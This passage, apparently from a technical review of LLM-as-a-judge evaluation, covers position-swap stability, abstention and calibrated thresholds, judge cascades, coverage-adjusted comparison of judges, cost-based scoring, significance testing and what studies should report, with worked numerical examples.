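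*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) later described an image classifier that rejects as many images as necessary to meet an acceptable error rate set by the user. The methods for language-model judges use the same approach.

Swapping the order once gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against coverage. The judge with 60 comparisons right in both orders, 10 wrong in both and 30 splits has 85.7% accuracy at 70% coverage. An evaluator can raise coverage by settling some splits by coin toss. Settling half of them gives 85% coverage and an expected accuracy of 79.4%. The evaluator can't raise accuracy by dropping more verdicts, because the test doesn't show which of the 70 stable ones are most likely to be wrong.

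### Confidence from both orders

A confidence score ranks all the comparisons, so the evaluator can set the cutoff anywhere. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, build one from the probabilities that a judge assigns to its two possible answers. They take the probability that response X is better when X comes first, and again when X comes second, and average the two. The further the average is from one half, the more confident the verdict. Here are five made-up comparisons:

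| Comparison | X better, shown first | X better, shown second | Average | Distance from ½ | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.43 | Stable |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.27 | Stable |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Split |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.04 | Stable |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.02 | Split |

The swap test accepts comparisons 1, 2 and 4, while a cutoff of 0.15 accepts 1, 2 and 3. The judge barely favoured X in both orders on comparison 4, but on comparison 3 it strongly favoured X in one order and slightly favoured Y in the other. A cutoff of 0.03 accepts four comparisons, and a cutoff of 0.3 accepts one.

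The average also settles splits better than a coin toss if position works as a fixed bonus. Suppose the judge rates X 0.5 above the other response and adds a bonus of 3 to whichever comes first. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives X a probability of 0.97 in first place and 0.08 in second. The average is 0.52, just above one half, so X wins. The response that the judge rates higher wins whatever the size of the bonus. In tests of four open models on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, choosing the winner by the average was more accurate than using a single random order for every model and benchmark, by 0.1 to 5 points.

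Badshah and colleagues also measured how well each score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The figures below give the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Judge and test set | Probability in one order | Swap agreement | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
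| Qwen2.5-14B, RewardBench | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Chatbot Arena | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, RewardBench | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Chatbot Arena | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Swap agreement does worst in every row, although it needs two runs of the judge and the probability from one order needs only one. One reason is that swap agreement can't rank comparisons within the stable group. Averaging the probabilities from both orders clearly helps Qwen, but for Llama, the larger model, it is hardly better than using one order.

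The score requires access to the judge's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The researchers removed the request for an explanation from the prompt so that they could read the probabilities from the first word of the answer. Without probabilities, one can run the judge several times and count votes, but with five runs the vote share separated right from wrong verdicts no better than chance in five of six tests.

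### A calibrated threshold and a cascade of judges

A confidence score of 0.9 doesn't mean the verdict is right 90% of the time, so Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human labels to set the cutoff.

The first part is a confidence measure called Simulated Annotators. The judge sees the same comparison up to five times, each time after a different set of example verdicts from human annotators. The method averages the probabilities for each verdict and uses the larger average as the confidence. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chat responses, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 21.7 points to 9.5. With random labels in the examples, the gap was still only 11.3 points, so most of the improvement there came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

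The second part sets the threshold using a few hundred comparisons with human labels. The method starts at the strictest threshold, counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the labels, and calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step, stopping before that limit exceeds the user's target. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement and the user accepts a 10% risk of missing it. If a threshold accepts 200 of the labelled comparisons, at most 14 may disagree with the labels. This 7% maximum is below the 10% target because a sample with 20 disagreements could easily come from a judge that is worse than the target.

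The resulting guarantee holds only if new comparisons come from the same source as the labelled ones. In that case, there is a 90% probability that the judge agrees with the human label on at least 90% of the comparisons it accepts. The guarantee doesn't cover any single verdict or how many comparisons the judge will accept. It also covers only agreement with the human labels, which may contain mistakes.

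The third part is a cascade. The small, cheap Mistral-7B judges first. If its confidence in a comparison is below its threshold, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the comparisons it receives from earlier judges. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is below its threshold too, the system abstains.

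On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of comparisons when it judged all of them. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade accepted verdicts on 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 made 17.5% of the accepted verdicts. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever it reported at least 85% probability covered 95.2% of comparisons but almost never met the target.

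The researchers also calibrated the thresholds on responses from one group of chat models and tested them on responses from another. The results trace an accuracy–coverage curve:

| Target agreement | Observed agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% |

Raising the target from 85% to 90% reduces coverage by more than 23 points. With five simulated annotators and a target of 85%, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. Using one simulated annotator lowered the cost to 0.66 times that baseline and reduced coverage by only about two points.

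*SCOPE* also calibrates its cutoff, but with a weaker guarantee. It holds the error rate to the target on average over possible calibration sets, so an individual calibration can exceed it. With 200 accepted comparisons and a 10% target, it allows 19 errors, while Jung and colleagues allow 14. At that target, with Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, *SCOPE* covered 54.3% of comparisons and Jung and colleagues' method covered 17.1%. These figures exaggerate the gain, because Badshah and colleagues ran the earlier method with a vote count that had only three possible values, while Jung and colleagues average probabilities.

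Both guarantees depend on calibration labels that are accurate and come from data similar to the test data. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated on RewardBench, where the judges do well, and tested on MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, the error rate was 15% to 20% instead of the promised 10%. Random mistakes in the calibration labels reduced coverage instead. When 10% of the labels were reversed, Llama's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 2%. Human annotators often disagree, so mistakes in the labels may be the more serious problem in practice.

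### Routing uncertain cases to a second mode

A judge may be uncertain because it lacks information that it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let the judge search the web. Their judge decides whether a single answer to a factual question is correct, rather than comparing two answers. It first judges from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it reads the top three search results and judges again. It abstains if its uncertainty is still above a second threshold.

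With a 20% limit on errors, search raised the coverage of one Qwen3-8B judge from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With a 10% limit, the same judge covered only 2% even with search. Reading the search results made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. The error rate stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of models and test sets. However, a small language model decided which verdicts counted as errors by comparing the answers with reference answers. The proof applies to thresholds fixed in advance, while the main results use the best pair of the many tried.

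Two further studies route comparisons to save money. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) trains a router that chooses whether a judge should reason before answering. Subramanian had cheap typed decision models judge first and sent low-confidence items to Claude Opus. On LLMBar, the test set from the instruction-following study, a first judge called Jev sent 10% of the items to Opus. The combination was right on 90.7% of items at 15% of the cost of using Opus alone, which was right on 91.7%. On JudgeBench, Jev had to send 60% of the items to Opus, and the combination was still two points less accurate than Opus alone. A weaker first judge, Kev-4B, had to send 80% of the LLMBar items to come within a point of Opus.

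Routing by confidence can't correct the first judge's confident errors, because those comparisons never reach the second judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that this routing worked less well on pairs designed to mislead through style and failed on prose with no reference answer.

### Predicting the reliability of a single verdict

Ba and colleagues estimate the risk of each panel verdict without labels. They combine three measures: how evenly the panel's predicted preference is split, how poorly each judge's confidence fits what the other judges' answers predict, and how much the probabilities move after a change such as swapping the responses. They convert each measure to a percentile among other comparisons, and a high percentile on any one raises the risk score.

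The third measure can reveal errors that a vote count does not. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge picked the same response in the original order, and that choice disagreed with the reference label. A vote count alone would rate this as the safest kind of verdict. But its sensitivity to changes was at the top of the scale, so its risk score was 0.967 out of 1.

The risk score is modestly better than simpler scores. In the half of the Arena comparisons that each score ranked safest, 19.5% of the majority verdicts were wrong with the risk score, against 22.9% with a ranking by how close the panel's average probability was to one half. The risk score by itself only ranks comparisons by risk, so an evaluator still needs some labelled comparisons to find out whether 5% or 20% of the verdicts in the safest half are wrong.

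### What to do with the set-aside comparisons

After abstaining, an evaluator still has to decide what to do with the comparisons that have no verdict. If someone or something else then judges them and is right on a share h, the general form of the identity gives a final accuracy over all comparisons of

c·a + (1 − c)·h.

Deciding the set-aside comparisons by coin toss gives an h of 0.5. A second judge or a human reviewer improves on that only with accuracy above 50% on those comparisons. Accuracy on the whole test set is a poor estimate of this, because the set-aside comparisons are harder than average.

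Suppose the judge with 30 splits in 100 compares two chat systems, X and Y, and X wins 49 of the 70 stable verdicts. A second judge would get 21 of the 30 splits right and pick X on 13. A human reviewer would match the label on 24 of the splits and pick X on 12.

| Treatment of the 30 splits | Accuracy | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85.7% of 70 verdicts | 70% |
| Tie, worth half a point | 75% | 64% |
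| Coin toss | 75% on average | 64% on average |
| Second judge | 81% | 62% |
| Human review | 84% | 61% |

Dropping the splits gives X its largest lead. As with accuracy, it divides the margin above 50% by the coverage, raising it from 14 points to 20. Counting the splits as ties or deciding them by coin toss treats the two systems as equally good on them, but they aren't here, since the reviewer prefers Y on 18 of them.

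Systems that need a winner usually toss a coin when a verdict splits, but in a vote among several judges this can overturn the majority of reliable verdicts. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, several judges each compare two solutions on one aspect, and a judge whose verdict splits casts a random vote. Suppose two judges reliably prefer X, one reliably prefers Y and two split. If the split judges abstained, X would win by two votes to one. When they vote at random, both choose Y a quarter of the time, and Y wins by three votes to two.

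Human review is most likely to correct the result, but there is little direct evidence of how well it works. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* marks uncertain cases for human review but does not carry out the review. Reviewers would also face the hardest cases. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts on each of 600 comparisons. On average, 90.2% of verdicts matched the majority on the comparisons their system accepted, compared with 81.5% on those it set aside. One reviewer's verdict is therefore weaker evidence on a set-aside comparison than on an accepted one.

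The price of review can also determine the threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes setting a cost for each rejection from fixing an error rate and accepting as many cases as possible. If a wrong verdict costs $10 and a reliable review costs $2, the evaluator should send every comparison where the judge is more than 20% likely to be wrong for review. This calculation needs a calibrated confidence score, which a swap test doesn't provide.

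### How deletion changes the population

Deletion removes some kinds of prompt more often than others, so the benchmark's result no longer reflects the original mix of prompts. In the example of X and Y, suppose that 50 of the prompts ask for code and 50 for creative writing, and that the judge is stable on 45 of the coding prompts and 25 of the writing prompts. After deletion, coding makes up 64% of the test instead of half. X wins 36 of the 45 coding verdicts (80%) and 13 of the 25 writing verdicts (52%), so the larger share of coding prompts raises X's overall win rate.

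Giving coding and writing prompts equal weight again lowers X's win rate from 70% to 66%, still above the 61% found by human review. Reweighting doesn't bring back the close comparisons missing from each kind of prompt, where X did worse.

Deleting every reversed verdict would leave only 44.6% of the pairs across the four families of open models that Awuni and colleagues tested. A strict error limit can remove even more. With a 10% limit and Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, *SCOPE* accepted 2.3% of the JudgeBench comparisons, so a win rate based on those comparisons would cover only the few questions on which that model was most confident.

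## Comparing judge models that cover different comparisons

When two judges give stable verdicts on different shares of a test set, the less stable judge can have the higher conditional agreement. For example, in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,700 multiple-choice questions on law and graduate-level subjects. Each question had an answer key and 4 to 32 options, so the test measured knowledge rather than agreement with human preferences. Each model saw every question in eight orders (the original, the reverse and six random ones), and the researchers then checked the answers that stayed the same in all eight. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the others.

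| Model | Same answer in all eight orders | Accuracy of those answers | Right in all eight, share of all questions | Same wrong answer in all eight, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 80.9% | 78.5% | 64% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 46.0% | 81.8% | 38% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.0% | 82.2% | 29% | 6% |

GLM-5.3-Flash had the most accurate unanimous answers, but it was right in all eight orders less than half as often as GPT-6.1-sol. Its overall accuracy was also lower, at about 55% in the original order compared with about 71% for GPT-6.1-sol. Song and colleagues caution that the models differ in overall accuracy and coverage, so the unanimous figures don't show how the models would rank at the same coverage.

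Option order explains only a small part of GLM's low coverage. When the researchers sent each question eight times in the same order, GLM gave the same answer all eight times on only 42.1% of questions. Requiring eight matching answers is also much stricter than requiring two. A model that gives its usual answer in 95% of runs will give it twice in a row on 90% of questions, but eight times on only 66%. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only between models that had the same number of runs.

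A made-up pairwise example is easier to take apart. Judge P has the familiar record on 100 comparisons: right in both orders on 60, wrong in both on 10 and split on 30. Judge Q is right in both on 46, wrong in both on 4 and split on 50. This table shows how their results overlap:

| | Q right in both | Q split | Q wrong in both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P right in both | 42 | 17 | 1 | 60 |
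| P split | 4 | 25 | 1 | 30 |
| P wrong in both | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 46 | 50 | 4 | 100 |

Q leads on conditional agreement, at 92.0% against 85.7%. P leads on order-averaged accuracy, at 75% against 71%.

### Scoring judges on a common set

An evaluator can restrict the scoring to the 45 comparisons where both judges gave a stable verdict. P is right on 43 of them (95.6%) and Q on 42 (93.3%), so Q's six-point lead disappears. P's score rises by almost ten points because eight of its ten wrong stable verdicts were on comparisons where Q split, which are now excluded.

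The test now scores both judges on the same comparisons, but it excludes the 25 on which only P was stable. P was right on 17 of those (68%), which is well below its accuracy on the common set but better than chance. Whether those 25 verdicts count for or against P depends on what the evaluator would otherwise do with the comparisons.

Song and colleagues compared how well models keep their correct answers when the order changes. They first took the questions each model got right in the original order and measured how many it also got right in the other seven orders. These questions differed between models, so the researchers repeated the calculation on a common set of 487 questions that all eight models had got right in the original order. The eight models included two versions of the decision model Jev.

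| Model | Right in all eight orders, share of its own initial successes | Right in all eight orders, share of the 487 shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| Jev 1.13 | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 64.1% | 84.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.0% | 69.6% |

Every model did better on the shared questions, presumably because questions that eight models all get right are easier than average. Using the shared questions also changed one conclusion. Qwen trailed Jev 1.13 by nine points when each model started from the questions it had itself answered correctly, but by only 0.2 points on the shared questions, with a 95% interval from 4.5 points behind to 3.7 ahead. GPT-6.1-sol still led Jev 1.13 by 13.3 points (9.9 to 16.6).

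The common set of 487 questions was only 29% of the collection. Common sets shrink quickly as judges are added. If five judges each gave stable verdicts on 70% of comparisons, independently of one another, all five would be stable on only 17% (0.7⁵). In practice, judges tend to be unstable on the same close comparisons, so the common set is usually larger than that but is made up of the easy comparisons. Cao and colleagues, who compared judges' opinions on attributes such as clarity, found small common sets with only two judges at a time. Both judges gave a stable answer on 26.1% of possible attribute comparisons for most pairs of responses, and on 18.7% for the pairs they had selected as subjective.

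A common set also depends on which judge models are in the study. Adding one very unstable judge removes comparisons for every judge and changes all their scores, so common-set scores from different panels can't be compared.

Differences in coverage matter little when few verdicts are missing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports accuracy both on the items a judge scored and on the items that all four judges in a group scored. In one test, a Gemini model matched the reference score exactly on 29.8% of its own items and 29.9% of the shared ones. Reporting both figures is an easy check. If they are close, differences in coverage are unlikely to explain a gap between judges.

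### Comparing judges at equal coverage

Another approach is to make every judge decide the same number of comparisons. Under forced choice, Q can reach P's 70 verdicts if a coin toss decides 20 of its 50 splits. On average, Q then gets 46 + 10 = 56 of the 70 right, or 80.0%, compared with P's 85.7%.

This reversal follows a general rule. Suppose a judge with coverage c and conditional agreement a settles splits by coin toss until it has verdicts on a larger share C of the comparisons. Its expected accuracy is

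[c·a + (C − c)/2] / C = ½ + c·(a − ½)/C = ½ + (A − ½)/C.

The last step uses the identity that links the two accuracy figures. Because coverage C is the same for every judge, the ranking depends only on A, the order-averaged accuracy. This is true at any coverage at least as high as that of the most stable judge. At 70% coverage, P scores 85.7% and Q scores 80.0%. At 100%, they score 75% and 71%.

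Lowering P's coverage to match Q's is harder, because it means dropping 20 of P's 70 stable verdicts, and the swap test can't rank those 70. If the 20 are chosen at random, P's accuracy stays at 85.7% on average, below Q's 92.0%. P's accuracy would be 100% if the 20 included all 10 of its errors, and 80% if they included none. The comparison at 50% coverage therefore depends on how well a confidence score ranks P's right verdicts above its wrong ones.

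Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used such rankings to compare ways of filtering the votes of ten judges. The basic filter kept a pair of responses only if at least 75% of the judges agreed, which left 969 of 2,000 pairs. Every other filter ranked the pairs by its own score and kept the top 969. In one test, the researchers reversed 10% of the reference labels, choosing pairs on which judges with strong position bias had favoured the rejected response. After the reversal, a majority of all the judges was nearly always wrong on these pairs. The 75% rule matched the labels on 82.4% of the pairs it kept, while a filter that counted only support from outside the five most position-biased judges reached 87.2%. Both filters kept the same number of pairs, so coverage can't explain the difference. However, the errors were artificial, so the result is better evidence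 for the protocol than for that filter.

Fixing the number of retained pairs is safer than choosing a threshold on old data and assuming it will give the same coverage on new data. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) notes that most papers on classifiers that may abstain don't sufficiently examine the coverage their methods reach, so it measures how far each method falls short of its target coverage, beyond a small tolerance.

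On the exam questions, Song and colleagues took each model's most frequent answer over the eight orders, which gives every question an answer. Coin tosses would be a poor way to fill the gaps here, because there are more than two options. Using the most frequent answer raised GLM's accuracy by 5.6 points compared with a single run, and GPT-6.1-sol's by only 0.5. GPT-6.1-sol is still ahead at full coverage, at roughly 72% to GLM's 62%.

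### Scoring over all comparisons

Order-averaged accuracy and both-orders accuracy avoid the matching problem because they score every judge on the whole test set, so a judge can't get a higher score by having its hardest comparisons left out.

Machine translation researchers faced a similar problem with automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. For each source sentence, evaluators measured the correlation between a metric's scores and human scores for about 15 translations. If a metric gave every translation the same score, the correlation was undefined and the evaluators left the sentence out. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) showed how to exploit this rule. They rounded one metric's scores into a few wide bands, so translations of similar quality received equal scores and many difficult sentences dropped out. The average correlation rose sharply,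 although the rounded scores contained less information. They also found that, because of these omissions, a 2022 competition had scored its entries on different sets of sentences, and that comparing those scores directly led to wrong conclusions.

The replacement is accuracy over every pair of translations. A pair counts as correct if the metric ranks it as people did, or gives a tie where people did. In one example with six translations, one metric gets 14 of the 15 pairs right (93%), including the ties, and another gets 9 right (60%) because it never gives ties. Three older correlation formulas ignore pairs that people scored as ties, so they give the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first only 0.78.

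This rule penalizes metrics that rarely give ties, so Deutsch and colleagues also use a procedure that chooses how many ties to add to each metric's scores. The same procedure could work for a judge that returns probabilities when the human labels include ties. When every label names a winner, recording a tie can only lower the score, and giving half credit for splits is simpler.

A score with all comparisons in its denominator can still improve when a judge gives fewer stable verdicts. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two error measures. Selective risk is the error rate on accepted cases, or 1 − a. Generalized risk is the share of all cases that the system accepts and gets wrong, or c·(1 − a). These are 14.3% and 10% for P, and 8% and 4% for Q. Q therefore does better on generalized risk, but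 a judge that split on everything would do better still, with a score of 0%, because it would make no stable errors. On the exam questions, GLM would rank first by this measure (6%) and GPT-6.1-sol last of the three (17%).

To compare systems that accept different cases, Traub and colleagues average generalized risk over all confidence thresholds, including the one at which the system accepts every case. They argue that the usual practice of averaging selective risk gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Switching to their average substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. The swap test has only one setting, so there are no thresholds to average over, and an evaluator has to decide directly how much to penalize a judge when its verdict changes with the order.

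### Putting a price on splits

Let w be the cost of a wrong verdict and r the cost of handling a comparison without one, for example by paying a person to decide. The expected loss per comparison is

loss = c·(1 − a)·w + (1 − c)·r.

For the exam questions, GPT-6.1-sol's loss is 0.174w + 0.191r and GLM's is 0.062w + 0.650r. GPT-6.1-sol is cheaper once r exceeds about 0.24w. If an error costs $10, the expected costs per 100 questions are:

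| Cost of each undecided question | GPT-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $193 | $138 | $127 |
| $2.20 | $216 | $203 | $205 |
| $4.00 | $250 | $300 | $322 |

GLM is the cheapest if an undecided question costs less than about $1.95, and GPT-6.1-sol is the cheapest if it costs more than about $2.60. Between those prices, Qwen is slightly cheaper than both. These figures leave out the cost of running each model eight times.

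The price r should also include the cost of the reviewer's mistakes. If review costs $1 and the reviewer gets 10% of the undecided questions wrong, each undecided question costs $1 + 0.1 × $10 = $2. On these figures, that makes Qwen cheaper than GLM.

The scores from the previous sections correspond to particular values of r. At r = 0, splits add no loss, and the total is proportional to generalized risk. At r = w/2, a split adds as much loss as a coin toss would on average, and ranking by loss is the same as ranking by order-averaged accuracy. At r = w, a split adds as much loss as an error, and ranking by loss is the same as ranking by both-orders accuracy. P has a lower loss than Q whenever r is above 0.3w, so P ranks higher on both accuracy figures, but Q ranks higher by loss if reviewing a split adds less than 0.3w.

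Conditional agreement leaves out splits, which has the same effect as penalizing each split by the judge's own average loss on a stable verdict. The penalty therefore varies by judge, from 0.14w per split for P to only 0.08w for Q. Q has more splits than P but a smaller penalty for each one, which is hard to justify if both judges' splits go to the same reviewer.

### Testing whether a difference is real

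Two judges that see the same comparisons should be compared in pairs, comparison by comparison. For both-orders accuracy, this is simple because both judges have the same denominator. P alone is right in both orders on 18 comparisons, and Q alone on 4. McNemar's test uses only these two counts:

(|18 − 4| − 1)² / (18 + 4) = 7.7.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so P's lead of 60 to 46 is unlikely to be due to chance. The result for order-averaged accuracy is weaker, with P leading by 4 points with a standard error of 2.9, because each of Q's extra splits still counts as half a point.

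Conditional agreement needs a different statistical test because its denominator varies between judges. Medical statisticians have the same problem with positive predictive values, the share of a test's positive results that are correct. Roldán-Nofuentes (2020), in *Compbdt*, works through a study in which 871 patients had two checks for heart disease. The exercise test was positive for 570 patients, of whom 88.1% had the disease, and the history of chest pain was positive for 620, of whom 89.4% had it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.37) under a statistical test designed for overlapping groups of unequal size. The formula would need changes before it could be applied to judges, because two judges can both be stable on a comparison when only one of them is right, whereas two positive results for the same patient are either both correct or both wrong.

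A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in these differences without a special formula. The evaluator randomly draws 100 comparisons from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and keeps all four verdicts on each comparison together. The evaluator then identifies the stable verdicts again, recalculates coverage and conditional agreement for both judges, and records the difference in each measure. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences in a measure form its interval. Recalculating coverage each time matters because the number of stable verdicts would vary between samples instead of staying at 70 for P and 50 for Q. For these two judges, the standard error of the difference in conditional agreement is about 4.6 points, so Q's lead of 6.3 points could easily be due to chance. The 20-point difference in coverage is much less likely to be due to chance, since its standard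 error is about 5 points.

Resampling should keep comparisons that share a source together. Song and colleagues resampled whole groups of related questions within each benchmark. Lukassen and colleagues used a bootstrap over items for their intervals and a permutation test to compare two judges. The permutation test randomly swaps which judge gave which answer within each item, then checks how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. Lukassen and colleagues also corrected for the number of tests, which is important in a large study because ten judges form 45 pairs and a few will differ significantly by luck.

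Counting every verdict as a separate observation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If P's 200 verdicts were independent, the standard error of its 75% accuracy would be 3.1 points. It is 3.4 because the two verdicts on a comparison are related, and it would be 4.3 for a judge with no splits. The problem grows with the number of judges. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a panel of ten judges significantly preferred one set of responses to another. On one type of question, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of their resampled sets of 100 pairs, while treating each pair as one observation gave one in only 52%.

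Low coverage also leaves fewer verdicts for measuring accuracy. GLM's 82.2% is based on 595 questions and GPT-6.1-sol's 78.5% on about 1,375. If the two sets were independent samples, the 3.7-point difference would be borderline, at about 1.9 standard errors. Because the sets overlap, testing the difference requires a paired bootstrap. The 0.4-point difference between GLM and Qwen is far too small to be meaningful. On a benchmark of 100 comparisons, a judge with 35% coverage would have 35 stable verdicts, and an 82% score would have a standard error of 6.5 points.

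Errors in measuring a judge's accuracy also affect the scores of the systems it evaluates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a system's score for the judge's error rates and include the uncertainty of those rates in the final interval. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Even if the judge could score unlimited responses, an interval narrower than 10 points would require about 200 human-labeled examples.

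A pairwise version of the correction shows why the accuracy figure must match the verdicts. Suppose P judges each comparison once, in random order, and picks system X on 60% of them. If P is equally accurate whichever system is better, its accuracy is 75%, and X is really better on

(0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 70%

of comparisons. An evaluator who put P's conditional agreement of 85.7% into the same formula would get 64%. The correction would be too small because it assumes that P makes fewer errors than it does.

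### What to report

Medicine has a well-tested format for results like these. Studies of diagnostic tests traditionally used a table with rows for positive and negative results and columns for patients with and without the disease. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, recommend a 3×2 table, which adds a row for valid but inconclusive results. Their example is a scan for bladder cancer that was inconclusive for 15% of patients. The scan was right for 99% of the patients with conclusive results and 84% of all patients. They call the share of conclusive results the "test yield", which corresponds to coverage, and the 84% "effectiveness", which corresponds to both-orders accuracy. From reviews covering 1,156 studies, they found that only 35% of the studies reported inconclusive results adequately.

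Medical researchers treat inconclusive results in different ways. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that leaving them out can limit a study to unrepresentative extremes, and recommends the conservative "intention to diagnose" approach, which counts them as errors. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* instead treats unreadable heart scans as missing data. On 26 studies, its model gave estimates close to those from leaving the scans out. "Missing data" reasonably describes a scan that failed for technical reasons, but it fits a split verdict less well, because the judge did answer and its answers changed, most often on close comparisons. *Intention-to-diagnose and distinct research foci in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Evans, Pennello and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right treatment depends on the research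 question, and recommends a separate analysis for each question.

For a pairwise judge under forced choice, the equivalent of the extra row is three counts: comparisons right in both orders, wrong in both, and split (right in only one). For P, these are 60, 10 and 30. Readers can use these counts to calculate coverage, conditional agreement, order-averaged accuracy, both-orders accuracy and the loss for any chosen penalty for a split. Unreadable verdicts need a separate count. A study comparing two judges should publish a cross-table like the one for P and Q, or preferably the individual verdicts, because each judge's totals alone aren't enough for a paired test.

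If the judge or the human raters could declare ties, the study also has to state its tie rule. For example, the rules of JudgeBench and the MT-Bench study would give different counts for the same verdicts. The study should list the judge's declared ties separately from splits, and human ties separately as well.

Finally, a study should report how often the better response came first and how many of the splits favoured each position. Lukassen and colleagues took their test items from CALM, a benchmark that, like RewardBench, always showed the better response first. They shuffled the order so that the better response came first in only half of the items.
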